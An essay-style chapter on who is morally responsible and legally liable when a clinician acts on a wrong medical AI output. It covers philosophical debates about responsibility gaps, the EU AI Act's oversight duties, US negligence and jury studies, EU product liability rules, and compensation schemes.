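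## Who is morally responsible when a clinician follows a wrong output?

Even a clinician who checks every output before acting on it will sometimes approve a wrong one, and a patient may die as a result. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone is to blame when this happens.

In *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) describe a case in which a radiologist suspects from an X-ray that a patient's tumour is malignant. An opaque model with a better record than his classifies it as benign, with high confidence. He has disagreed with the model several times before and been wrong, so he defers to it and doesn't recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies because treatment starts too late. Without the model, the radiologist would have acted on his own opinion.

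### Knowledge and control

On most philosophical accounts, people aren't to blame for a harm if they didn't know the relevant facts or had too little control over what happened, unless that ignorance or lack of control was their own fault. A radiologist who never read the model's instructions, for example, couldn't be excused for not knowing its limits.

| | What they knew or could have known | What they controlled |
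|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | His own reading and the model's record, but not that this output was wrong | Whether to recommend a biopsy |
| Hospital | Roughly how often the model misses cancer in its patients | Whether to use the model, and what staff do when they disagree with it |
| Developer | The model's error rate in tests | The training data, the alarm threshold and the warnings to users |
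| Regulator | The evidence that the developer submitted | Whether the developer could sell the model, and on what conditions |

The radiologist clearly had control, but it is harder to judge whether he knew enough to act differently. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that he is right 80% of the time and the model 90%. Suppose also that these rates apply to malignant and benign tumours alike, and that his errors are unrelated to the model's. If 500 of 1,000 tumours are malignant, there will be 130 cases in which he suspects cancer and the model indicates a benign tumour, and 40 of those patients (31%) will have cancer. If only 100 of the 1,000 are malignant, there will be 170 such disagreements, and 8 of those patients (just under 5%) will have cancer.

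If a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as a needless biopsy, the threshold rule favours a biopsy whenever the chance of cancer is above 5%. So the clinician should have recommended a biopsy where half of the tumours are malignant, even though the model was probably right. Deferring to the model was barely defensible where one in ten is malignant. The model's high confidence would lower the chance of cancer in both settings, but the fact that it is usually right isn't enough to excuse him.

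The hospital could have estimated how many cancers the model would miss, though it couldn't have known that the model was wrong about this patient. If the model misses 4% of cancers and the hospital sees 500 cancers a year, the model will wrongly classify about 20 a year as benign. The hospital is to blame if it never tested the model on its own patients, or if it made disagreeing with the model so troublesome that staff stopped doing it. If it did test the model and found that using it reduced missed cancers overall, blaming the hospital for this death seems harsh.

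Likewise, the developer is to blame if it trained the model carelessly or hid a known weakness. The regulator is to blame if it ignored evidence of a fault or never asked for any, but it can't insist on software that is never wrong. If all four took reasonable care, nobody seems to be to blame.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from ordinary objects. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible, because people know how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias then argues that machines that learn don't fit this pattern:

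1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if that person can control and predict it well enough.
2. Some machines change their own rules while they operate, so neither the manufacturer nor the user can control and predict them well enough.
3. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm those machines do.

One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy samples. Its designers accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely. False alarms are the less dangerous error, though a healthy person who gets a false diagnosis may suffer badly. Matthias rejects the obvious remedy of having an expert check each diagnosis, because the program was meant for places that have no expert.

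The second premise doesn't fit a model that stays unchanged after sale. Lang and colleagues put more weight on opacity, because nobody can say why an opaque model misread one scan or how to keep it from making the same mistake again.

The first premise is ambiguous. If it means that someone must be able to predict each output, the requirement is too strict, because we hold doctors responsible for prescribing a drug even though they can't predict which patient will react badly to it. It could also mean that someone must be able to predict how often the machine goes wrong, which developers and hospitals can often do by testing.

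Matthias also accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault. If a remotely controlled vehicle on Mars falls into a hole in a sandstorm, society blames no one and shares the cost. A defender of the responsibility gap therefore needs to explain why the patient's death is different. The best explanation is that a person used to answer for decisions like this one. If the radiologist had misread the X-ray unaided, the family could have asked him why.

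### Is there really a gap?

Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), thinks we can still hold the clinician responsible. Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, sets out two of Tigard's reasons. People who use AI help to cause the result, and they should take its opacity into account before using it. Human decisions can be opaque too, for instance when a doctor has an unconscious bias, and we still hold doctors responsible for them.

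The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci similarly argues that people who delegate a task keep responsibility for it. A hospital that allocates scarce resources with a computerised lottery is as responsible for the result as if its staff had thrown darts at a board. Lang and colleagues reply that the lottery only carries out a decision the hospital has already made, whereas the radiologist used the model to help him decide. This difference is real, but it doesn't clearly reduce his responsibility, since a doctor who looks up a dose in a textbook also gets help with a decision and remains responsible for it.

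Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that there is too much responsibility rather than too little. On his view, people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if they did nothing wrong. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a careful lorry driver kills a child through bad luck. Blaming the driver would be wrong, but it would be callous of him to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened. Someone who opens a door and breaks a vase behind it owes no such account, because people have no duty to look out for vases when they open doors.

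David Shoemaker, another philosopher, disagrees. He argues that the driver isn't answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect any judgement the driver made. But the radiologist did make a judgement, so he would have to answer for it on either view.

By Kiener's test, the hospital and the developer probably owe the family an answer as well. He thinks the real difficulty is dealing with so many responsible people in practice. A family that writes to the radiologist, the hospital and the developer may find that each refers them to the other two.

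### Assigning responsibility in advance

Lang and colleagues think there is a gap and want people to fill it voluntarily. They divide it into four tasks:

- Developers should anticipate where the model will fail and prevent the harm.
- Clinicians and hospitals should explain the model's outputs to patients.
- Clinicians and hospitals should answer for harm after it happens.
- Developers should stop the same error from happening again.

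For the radiologist, this would mean telling the family that he relied on a tool that is rarely wrong, that his decision did grave harm, and that he is sorry. The hospital might help with their financial losses, even if it doesn't regard the error as malpractice.

Lang and colleagues hold that a person who refuses one of these tasks does something wrong but isn't to blame for it. They argue that refusing is wrong because developers, hospitals and clinicians all chose to make or use a model that they knew would sometimes fail in ways nobody could explain.

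This is a good reason to accept responsibility, but it also undermines the claim that there was a gap. People are ordinarily responsible for risks they knowingly impose on others, so if the developer and the hospital knew the risk and chose to take it, they don't need to volunteer for responsibility. If the arrangement really were voluntary, it would also be fragile, since a company could decline. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, observes that manufacturers often disclaim the legal exposure that the clinician carries.

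The division of tasks also gives hospitals too little to do. A developer can't easily see how its model performs at a particular hospital, as Michigan's experience with the first Epic sepsis model showed. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a 2026 review, divides the tasks better. Developers define what the system is for, document its limits and validate updates. Hospitals test it locally, train staff, monitor results and respond to incidents. Clinicians interpret the output for the patient in front of them. The review spreads the tasks this way because clinicians can't inspect the training data, change an update or detect a gradual decline in performance on their own.

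### The output as a second opinion

In 2022, the philosophers Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel proposed that the doctor in charge treat the AI's output as a second opinion. The doctor can go ahead if the output agrees with their own diagnosis, but must consult another human if it conflicts. Under this rule, the radiologist would have had to show the X-ray to a colleague before deciding against a biopsy.

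With the figures used earlier, the doctor and the model are both right about 72 patients in 100 and disagree about 26. If a colleague is right about 80% of those 26, following the colleague adds about 21 right answers, for a total of about 93. Always deferring to the model gives 90, so the rule does better only if the colleague is right in more than about 69% of the disagreements. A colleague who tends to make the same mistakes as the first doctor, or who has already seen the model's answer, may not be right that often.

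The rule gives the doctor a manageable duty. A radiologist who consulted a colleague and was still wrong could honestly say that he had tried to find out. But the rule does not help the 2 patients in 100 about whom the doctor and the model are both wrong, because no colleague would be consulted. It also takes up a colleague's time for about a quarter of patients, and many of the Kenyan clinical officers had no senior colleague to ask.

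In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study on melanoma, a few highly experienced clinicians described already using AI in roughly this way, turning to it when they were still unsure after making their own assessment. They disagreed about whether this was like asking an expert, an equal or a less expert colleague. Kempt and Nagel's rule is stricter, because a doctor who feels sure would have to consult too.

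### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the reverse, in which the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, protecting the system and the organisations behind it. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot switched off after ice blocked the speed sensors, and pilots used to automated flight suddenly had to fly by hand. They made serious mistakes, but blaming only the pilots ignores how relying on automation had left them unprepared.

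Clinicians could easily end up in the same position. In the 2025 interview study *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, a legal and policy expert compared relying on the physician's check to a football team that orders "everybody off the field except the goalie."

Whether a clinician is in a moral crumple zone depends on how much they could really have done. The Duke Health AI Evaluation & Governance Program's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that lists four requirements for effective oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and the practical ability to intervene. The first corresponds to the knowledge condition of blame and the others to control. Formal authority to challenge an output isn't enough. The Infobae columnist describes a tool whose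 recommendation a doctor can accept with one click but can question only by reconstructing the information and filling in forms. He concludes that a person without real power to change a decision should not bear full responsibility for it.

Elish's idea doesn't excuse everyone who works with a bad system. If Cigna's doctors did sign about one denial a second, as patients allege, they must have known they weren't reviewing the claims properly. They had little control over the software, but they could have refused to sign. The radiologist is in between, because he had the authority and probably the time to recommend a biopsy, but his record against the model gave him a reason to doubt his judgment.

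### Doctors or developers?

Toro-Tobon and colleagues make a related argument about prior review, a policy borrowed from engineering. It protects patients only if clinicians can care for them and reliably catch the errors of complex systems at the same time. That assumption is fragile because clinicians already work at the limits of their time and attention. Yet the policy makes them the final guarantors of safety, which should be largely the developers' job.

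The experiments on planted errors support the claim that clinicians can't do this reliably. It is harder to establish that responsibility has moved, because that would require evidence that developers take less care when they expect a doctor to check the output. But the American exemption for decision support that a clinician can review is one clear example, because the possibility of a clinician's check replaces the regulator's, even if most clinicians never check.

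The American physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman argue in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* that responsibility should stay with the clinician. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks. But they argue that the question of what to do about a diagnosis has no single correct answer, because it means choosing which risks a particular patient should take. Trials often leave out people with several illnesses or unusual goals, so good doctors frequently depart from the textbook answer, and "someone must answer for that deviation."

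This argument is strong when applied to treatment decisions. Suppose a guideline recommends a blood thinner for a man who falls often and dreads a stroke more than a bleed. An accurate estimate of both risks would help, but he also needs someone who will discuss them with him, make a recommendation and still be there if the decision turns out badly.

Parsons and Rodman add that a clinician who will have to answer for the result weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences. That is probably true, but the difference doesn't always benefit the patient, as the pressure to order a biopsy in the thyroid case shows.

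*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, a 2026 article on medical ethics, supports the same side by arguing that a clinician can't transfer accountability to a tool, because a tool is not a moral agent. This is true, but it doesn't show that the clinician must keep all the accountability, because the people who built the tool and those who bought it are moral agents too.

A more radical view is that clinicians shouldn't have the final say. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* describes an article in which the investor Vinod Khosla, the health technology executive Neal Khosla and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel argue that keeping humans in the loop may eventually make care worse, since AI alone could outperform both doctors and doctors using AI. In a survey in the same report, 99% of physicians said that physicians should keep final authority over AI-assisted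 recommendations. Physicians have an obvious interest in that answer, and wanting authority doesn't mean accepting all the blame. In the British study *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, most participants held clinicians ultimately responsible, but one doctor who signs treatment orders asked how much of the blame for wrong advice "falls on the developers".

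Parsons and Rodman's answer to the Khoslas and Emanuel works only where the right choice depends on the patient's aims. If the question is whether a tumour is malignant, accountability doesn't improve a less accurate doctor's diagnosis. Parsons and Rodman's position also demands a lot of hospitals, because they say ownership is real only when the clinician still reasons about the decision, and a doctor with two minutes and a queue of outputs to approve doesn't do that.

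### Blame, explanation, repair and prevention

Much of this dispute comes from using one word for four things.

| | Who has it | In the radiologist's case |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | Anyone who acted badly with enough knowledge and control | The radiologist, if the chance of cancer clearly justified a biopsy; otherwise perhaps nobody |
| Duty to explain | Anyone who helped to cause a harm they had a duty to guard against | The radiologist first, then the hospital and the developer |
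| Duty to repair | Those who can make up for the loss, especially if they gain from the system | Mainly the hospital and the developer |
| Duty to prevent | Those with the information and power to stop the next error | The developer and the hospital, with radiologists reporting what they notice |

Matthias defines responsibility to include both blame and the duty to explain. His argument from lack of control is much stronger for blame than for the duty to explain, because the radiologist can explain why he deferred to the model even though he can't explain the model itself.

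Giubilini similarly argues that denying the gap is plausible if it means that doctors must still answer for what happened. A doctor might answer that she used a tool more accurate than herself because that was best for the patient. If everyone accepted this, she would escape blame, but only because she had something to answer for and answered it well. Giubilini adds that anyone who still sees a gap must think doctors owe patients something more than the most accurate method available, and should say what it is.

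Doctors can prepare for the duty to explain by recording why they accepted or rejected an output. Sánchez cites a recommendation that they do so, and that "the system produced it" shouldn't count as a reason. If hospitals required reasons for accepting an output as well as for overriding it, the endocrinologist in the thyroid case would no longer find it easier to agree with the tool than to disagree.

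Toro-Tobon and colleagues focus mainly on prevention, while Parsons and Rodman focus on who answers for a treatment decision. A hospital could accept both arguments by making its monitoring staff and the developer responsible for finding the model's errors, and the doctor responsible for the choice made with the patient. These responsibilities overlap. When the radiologist decided not to recommend a biopsy, he made a treatment choice based on the model's mistake, so he would have to explain the choice and the developer would have to address the mistake.

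Repair gets the least attention, perhaps because people assume it must wait until someone is found at fault. The Infobae columnist points out that correcting an algorithm does nothing for the people it has already harmed, and that finding them, reviewing their cases and offering them a remedy are separate obligations. After the radiologist's patient died, the hospital could look for other patients whose tumours a radiologist had thought suspicious and the model had classified as benign. It could call them back for another examination that week, before anyone had settled who was to blame.

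## What does the law ask of the reviewer, and who is liable?

A hospital can help injured patients before anyone has decided who was to blame, but a court usually has to decide that before ordering anyone to pay. Safety rules are meant to prevent harm, and liability rules determine who pays for it afterwards. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, point out that a safety law that makes the doctor supervise an AI system also gives a court a reason to hold the doctor liable when supervision fails.

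### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act divides the work of oversight between the developer and the organisation that uses the system. The developer's part is in Article 14. In the July 2026 text, which the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces, the developer of a "high-risk" system must design it so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
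- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse an output
- stop it safely, with a button or something similar

How much human oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and where people use it. The only outputs that Article 14 requires people to confirm before anyone acts on them are remote identifications of a person from their face or other biometric data. Giorgetti and colleagues think the Act rules out fully autonomous decision support, but the text doesn't clearly do so. A developer could argue that audits and a stop button are enough oversight for software that reports normal chest X-rays.

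The AI Act requires only that the developer enable doctors to be aware of automation bias, which is much easier than preventing it. The doctors in Pakistan who were trained in AI still did much worse when its advice contained errors. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe the division of responsibility for reducing the bias as asymmetric, because the Act mentions the bias only in the developer's duties. Yet the hospital controls the workload and paperwork that make it tempting to agree with the software.

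The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the hospital's duties. A hospital must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think that the system endangers patients even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and promptly tell the developer and the authorities.

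Article 26 doesn't mention time, though "support" could reasonably include it. Giorgetti and colleagues imagine a clinic that buys an accurate sepsis or cancer tool, tells its doctors to check the outputs instead of assessing patients fully, and then gives them more patients because checking is quicker. The doctors would have authority and perhaps good training, but would probably approve almost every output. A regulator who read "support" narrowly might still find that the clinic had complied.

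Hospitals must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Six months would be far too short for the thyroid tool, because a patient may learn only years later that a doctor dismissed a correct flag. Without the log, neither the patient nor the doctor could show what the tool had reported.

### Which medical systems, and when?

Most medical AI counts as high-risk under the Act's rule for products that already have their own safety laws. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an assessment by an outside testing body. Most diagnostic and decision support software needs that assessment. The rule doesn't cover a few low-risk devices, which makers can certify themselves.

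None of these duties applies to devices yet. The EU postponed them in a 2026 law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the new date for AI in medical devices and other regulated products as August 2, 2028. Systems on the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency triage, must comply from December 2, 2027. (Taylor Wessing gives the original date for devices as August 2027. MedTech Europe (2026), the industry's trade association, gives August 2026, which was the general date for high-risk systems.)

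Some devices will be exempt for longer. A developer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A thyroid tool that goes on sale in July 2028 could therefore stay exempt for years, and its maker would have a reason not to improve it.

The final law also contains a compromise over duplicated rules. In March 2026, Parliament wanted devices to keep their high-risk label but have the AI duties applied through device law. The campaign group Health Action International objected in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that the label would then carry no meaningful obligations. The adopted text made that change only for machinery. But the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) say the Commission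 should be able to limit a particular AI Act duty where device law already gives equal protection.

The same argument has resumed over the Commission's December 2025 proposal to reform device law itself. Parliament's health committee adopted its position on December 3, 2026, by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the committee supports removing AI requirements that overlap with device law and wants the Commission to write rules suited to medical AI. The full Parliament is due to vote in its December 14–17 session and must then negotiate with national governments.

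The German testing association TÜV-Verband warns that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients, though its members earn money from testing. A more specific worry is that taking devices out of the Act could remove hospitals' duties under Article 26 without replacing them, because device law mostly regulates manufacturers. The committee seems to have noticed this, since it also wants hospitals to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices.

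### Negligence and the unusual dose

In the United States, an injured patient usually sues for negligence. The patient must show that the doctor owed them a duty, fell below the standard of care, and thereby caused an injury. The standard of care is what a reasonably competent clinician would have done in the circumstances, and courts normally rely on expert witnesses to establish it.

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, worked out what this means for a doctor who receives advice from AI. Their grid depends on whether the advice matches the standard of care, whether it is right, and whether the doctor follows it. Suppose the standard dose of a drug is 10 mg, and the software recommends either 10 mg or 20 mg for a particular patient:

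| Software recommends | Best dose for this patient | Doctor gives | Patient harmed? | Doctor liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mg | 10 mg | 10 mg | No | No |
| 10 mg | 10 mg | 20 mg | Yes | Yes |
| 10 mg | 20 mg | 10 mg | Yes | No |
| 10 mg | 20 mg | 20 mg | No | No |
| 20 mg | 20 mg | 20 mg | No | No |
| 20 mg | 20 mg | 10 mg | Yes | No |
| 20 mg | 10 mg | 20 mg | Yes | Yes |
| 20 mg | 10 mg | 10 mg | No | No |

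The doctor is liable only if they give the unusual dose and it harms the patient, so a doctor who always gives the usual 10 mg is never liable, whatever the software recommends.

That is a bad incentive if the software is good. Suppose it recommends 20 mg for 100 patients and is right about 90 of them. A doctor who follows the advice harms 10 patients and could be liable to all 10, while a doctor who ignores it harms 90 and is liable to none. Price and colleagues concluded that the law encouraged doctors to use AI only to confirm what they already planned to do, which wastes most of its value.

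They also expected the standard of care to change. If competent doctors come to rely on a well-tested dosing tool, following its advice to give 20 mg becomes the standard. A doctor would then be liable to no patients for following the tool, but could be liable to 90 for ignoring it.

A court could also change the standard of care before the profession does. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the supreme court of Washington State found two eye doctors negligent for not testing a woman in her early thirties for glaucoma, even though the profession didn't routinely test people under 40. The test was cheap and harmless, so the judges thought she should have had it. Few courts have followed that decision, but a lawyer could make much the same argument about software that takes a few seconds to run. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law often influence judges, approved a new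 summary of malpractice law that gives customary practice less weight than courts traditionally have.

The change would help patients when the tool is usually right, but it wouldn't reward good judgement, because cautious doctors would switch from ignoring unusual advice to following it. The 10 patients for whom 20 mg is wrong need a doctor who notices something the tool missed, such as failing kidneys. A court could protect that doctor by setting a standard of care that requires doctors to consider the advice properly and accepts either dose if they have a sound reason for it.

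### What would a jury think?

American juries decide many malpractice cases, and they may not apply the grid as neatly as law professors do. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* with a representative sample of 2,000 American adults. Each participant read one of four stories in which a doctor's treatment decision harmed a patient. The AI had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the recommendation.

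When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly protect the doctor. The mock jurors' judgments therefore matched the grid for standard advice, but did not support the idea that doctors are safe if they ignore unusual advice. The researchers concluded that liability was unlikely to discourage doctors from using AI and might even encourage them.

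Bernstein and colleagues (2025) examined a more common kind of mistake in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. They asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Some participants read that the radiologist had not used AI, some that the AI had missed the problem too, and some that the AI had flagged it. These are the shares who sided with the patient:

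| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI had flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The radiologist fared only slightly better when the AI system had also missed the problem than when there was no AI, and the differences could be due to chance. The radiologist fared considerably worse when the AI had flagged the problem. For the brain bleed, the share siding with the patient was almost 23 percentage points higher when the AI had flagged the bleed than when it had also missed it.

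Some of that is reasonable, because a radiologist who ignores a clear warning may have been careless. But a jury sees only the flags that turned out to be right. Suppose a radiologist dismisses 100 flags, and 95 are false alarms. Those 95 patients avoid needless tests and have no reason to sue. Each of the other five could show a jury a record that the AI found the disease and the doctor dismissed it. A radiologist who worries about those five cases has a strong reason to order tests for all 100 patients.

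Bernstein and colleagues found that telling participants about the AI's error rates could make them more sympathetic to the radiologist. Defence lawyers can use this finding, and it gives hospitals another reason to measure how often their tools raise false alarms. In both experiments, people read a short account of a case and judged it on their own. Real jurors hear opposing experts, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another, so the percentages don't predict how often patients would win.

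### When does the hospital pay?

An American hospital is generally liable when its employees are negligent at work, such as when a nurse ignores a sepsis alarm. But many hospital doctors are independent contractors, and courts don't always hold the hospital liable for their negligence.

A hospital can also be negligent itself. Courts in many states require hospitals to choose and maintain equipment carefully and to have sensible policies for using it. A patient could argue that a hospital breached this duty by introducing the thyroid tool without testing it locally, by ignoring staff who reported false alarms, or by leaving doctors too little time to check the tool's output. Such a claim would be strong against the clinic that Giorgetti and colleagues imagine. They worry that the doctor will otherwise become a "liability sponge", a phrase from Elish and Tim Hwang for a person who absorbs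 liability for a machine's mistakes.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish a radiologist who corrects one AI-generated report from people who monitor the system's results over time to retrain or redesign it. If a fault shows up only across hundreds of patients' results, it makes little sense to blame the radiologist for missing it in one report. Records that show the pattern would help a patient prove that the hospital should have acted, so a badly advised hospital could be tempted not to keep any.

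### When does the developer pay?

In the United States, suing the developer is usually harder. A patient may claim that the software was defectively designed or lacked adequate warnings, but courts have often treated software as information or a service, and the strict rules about defective products may not apply to those. Developers of medical products can also rely on the "learned intermediary" rule. For example, a drug company generally has to warn the doctor about side effects, not the patient, because the doctor is supposed to use the warning when prescribing.

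That rule is harder to justify for an opaque model. A doctor who knows that a drug can harm the kidneys can test the patient's kidneys. But knowing only that a model is wrong 5% of the time doesn't help the doctor tell whether it is wrong about this patient. A warning should do less to protect the developer from liability if it gives the doctor no way to prevent the harm.

Liability also depends on whether the software is a medical device and, if so, how closely the FDA reviewed it. The devices examined most closely are the hardest to sue over. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal requirements generally prevent patients from bringing state-law claims about the design or labelling of a device that has passed the FDA's most demanding review. But most AI devices reach the market through an easier route, on which the developer shows that the product is substantially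 equivalent to one already on sale. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the court allowed state-law claims over a device that had taken this route.

Decision support that is exempt from device rules gets no such protection. However, the exemption requires that a clinician be able to review the basis of each recommendation, so the developer can argue that the clinician should have caught the mistake. The patient's best reply is evidence that the clinician couldn't have caught it in practice. Patients can sue over software that the FDA has never reviewed, but they won't have an FDA file to help show what the developer knew.

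### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU is making it easier to sue developers. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, replaces rules from 1985. Member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it covers products that go on sale after that date. Under both the old and new rules, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

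The directive makes several changes that matter for clinical AI:

- Software is expressly a product, including AI, whether it comes inside a machine or over the internet.
- A court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence if the patient has presented a plausible claim. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of injury.
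- If technical complexity makes a defect or its role in the injury excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume it once the patient shows that it is likely.
- Developers can be liable for defects that arise after sale while the product is still under their control, including through updates or a failure to provide safety updates.
- Developers can't use a contract to exclude their liability to an injured person.

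These rules wouldn't make the developer pay for every wrong output. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Nobody can expect a test to find every cancer, so one missed cancer doesn't prove a defect. A patient would have a much better case if the thyroid tool missed 15% of cancers after its maker claimed 5%, or did badly on a group of patients the maker had never tested it on.

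The delay to the AI Act weakens the presumption that a product is defective if it breaks safety rules. Once Article 14 applies, a patient might show that a tool breaches it by making an output nearly impossible to override, and ask the court to presume a defect. Article 14 would not yet apply to a device injury in 2027, so the patient would have to rely on device law or prove the defect another way.

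Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can become liable as its manufacturer. A hospital that retrains a model on its own patients' data without the developer's involvement might take on that liability, even if retraining was a sensible response to poor local results.

Each country's own law still governs negligence claims against doctors. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI, but in 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. A European patient may therefore find it easier to sue the company that built the tool than the doctor who relied on it.

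### What have courts decided?

There is little case law on injuries from clinical AI. When Mello and Guha looked for American decisions for *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024), they had to rely mainly on cases about ordinary software. The lawsuits over insurers' algorithms concern refusals to pay for care, so they won't establish what a doctor should do with an AI's wrong diagnosis.

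*Lowe v. Cerner* is one of the closest decisions, though it involved no AI. A surgeon ordered continuous oxygen monitoring for a patient after an operation, but the electronic record system scheduled it to start the next morning. The patient suffered brain damage. In 2022 a federal appeals court revived the claim that Cerner, the system's developer, had designed it badly. Although the surgeon had entered and signed the order, the court thought a jury might find the developer at fault. A patient could use the same reasoning against an AI tool that makes a predictable mistake easy to make and hard to correct.

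Patients have begun to sue over AI itself. Reuters reported in February 2026 that two patients in Texas had sued over strokes they suffered after sinus surgery. The same surgeon had operated on both of them using TruDi, a navigation system that shows where instruments are inside the head. TruDi's maker had added AI to it, and the patients allege that the system misled the surgeon. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, says there is no credible evidence that the system or its AI caused the injuries. Causation will probably be the hard question, because sinus surgery can damage an artery even when no software is used.

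The lack of court decisions doesn't show that patients haven't been injured, because many malpractice claims end in private settlements, and a patient who never learns that a tool influenced the doctor can't sue over it. The legal uncertainty also affects doctors' behaviour, since they have to guess whether a court would prefer them to follow the software or ignore it.

### Who should pay?

Without waiting for new law, hospitals can ask developers for indemnity, a contractual promise to cover certain losses. Mello and Guha advise hospitals to negotiate for it, particularly while competition gives buyers some power. Digital Diagnostics' acceptance of liability for its eye test works similarly. But an indemnity protects a hospital only if the developer can pay, and a small clinic may have to accept whatever terms it is offered. Patients can still sue the doctor, and the claim may go on the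 doctor's record even if someone else pays.

Shared liability would divide the cost according to what each party did. Suppose a court awards a patient $1 million and assigns 20% of the fault to the doctor, 30% to the hospital and 50% to the developer. This fits the facts better than making the doctor pay everything. But if each pays only its own share and the developer has gone bankrupt, the patient loses $500,000. Many legal systems avoid this by letting the patient collect the full amount from any party at fault, which can then try to recover the others' shares from them. That protects the patient but can leave the best-insured party, often the hospital or doctor, paying for the developer's mistake. Giorgetti and colleagues also warn that courts have no settled way to set the shares.

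A safe harbour protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions. One version would protect doctors who follow a well-tested tool. This would solve the problem of the unusual dose but make automation bias worse, because a doctor with doubts would lose the protection by acting on them. A better version would protect any doctor who considered the output and recorded a reasonable ground for accepting or rejecting it. The endocrinologist who dismissed the thyroid tool's flag because the scan showed a cyst would then have the same protection as one who ordered a biopsy.

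Developers want safe harbours too. The RISE Act, which the American senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would shield AI developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their products, if the developers publish information about how the products work and where they fail. Better documentation would be welcome, but the bill would leave doctors responsible for errors that no documentation could help them recognise in a particular patient, and it would remove one of developers' main financial reasons to prevent those errors.

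An insurance fund would pay injured patients without asking who was at fault. The United States has done this for certain vaccine injuries since the 1980s, with money from a small tax on each dose. For AI, the basic levy would be

levy per use = chance of a serious injury × average compensation

If a tool seriously injured one patient in 50,000 and the average payment was $500,000, the levy would be $10 per use, plus the cost of running the fund. That is affordable for a cancer scan but probably not for a tool that doctors consult 20 times a day, unless its injury rate is much lower. Patients would be paid faster and wouldn't need to understand the model. The fund would still have to determine whether the AI caused the injury, which is difficult when the patient was already ill. Careful and careless developers would also pay the same flat levy, so the fund should charge more for tools that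 cause more injuries.
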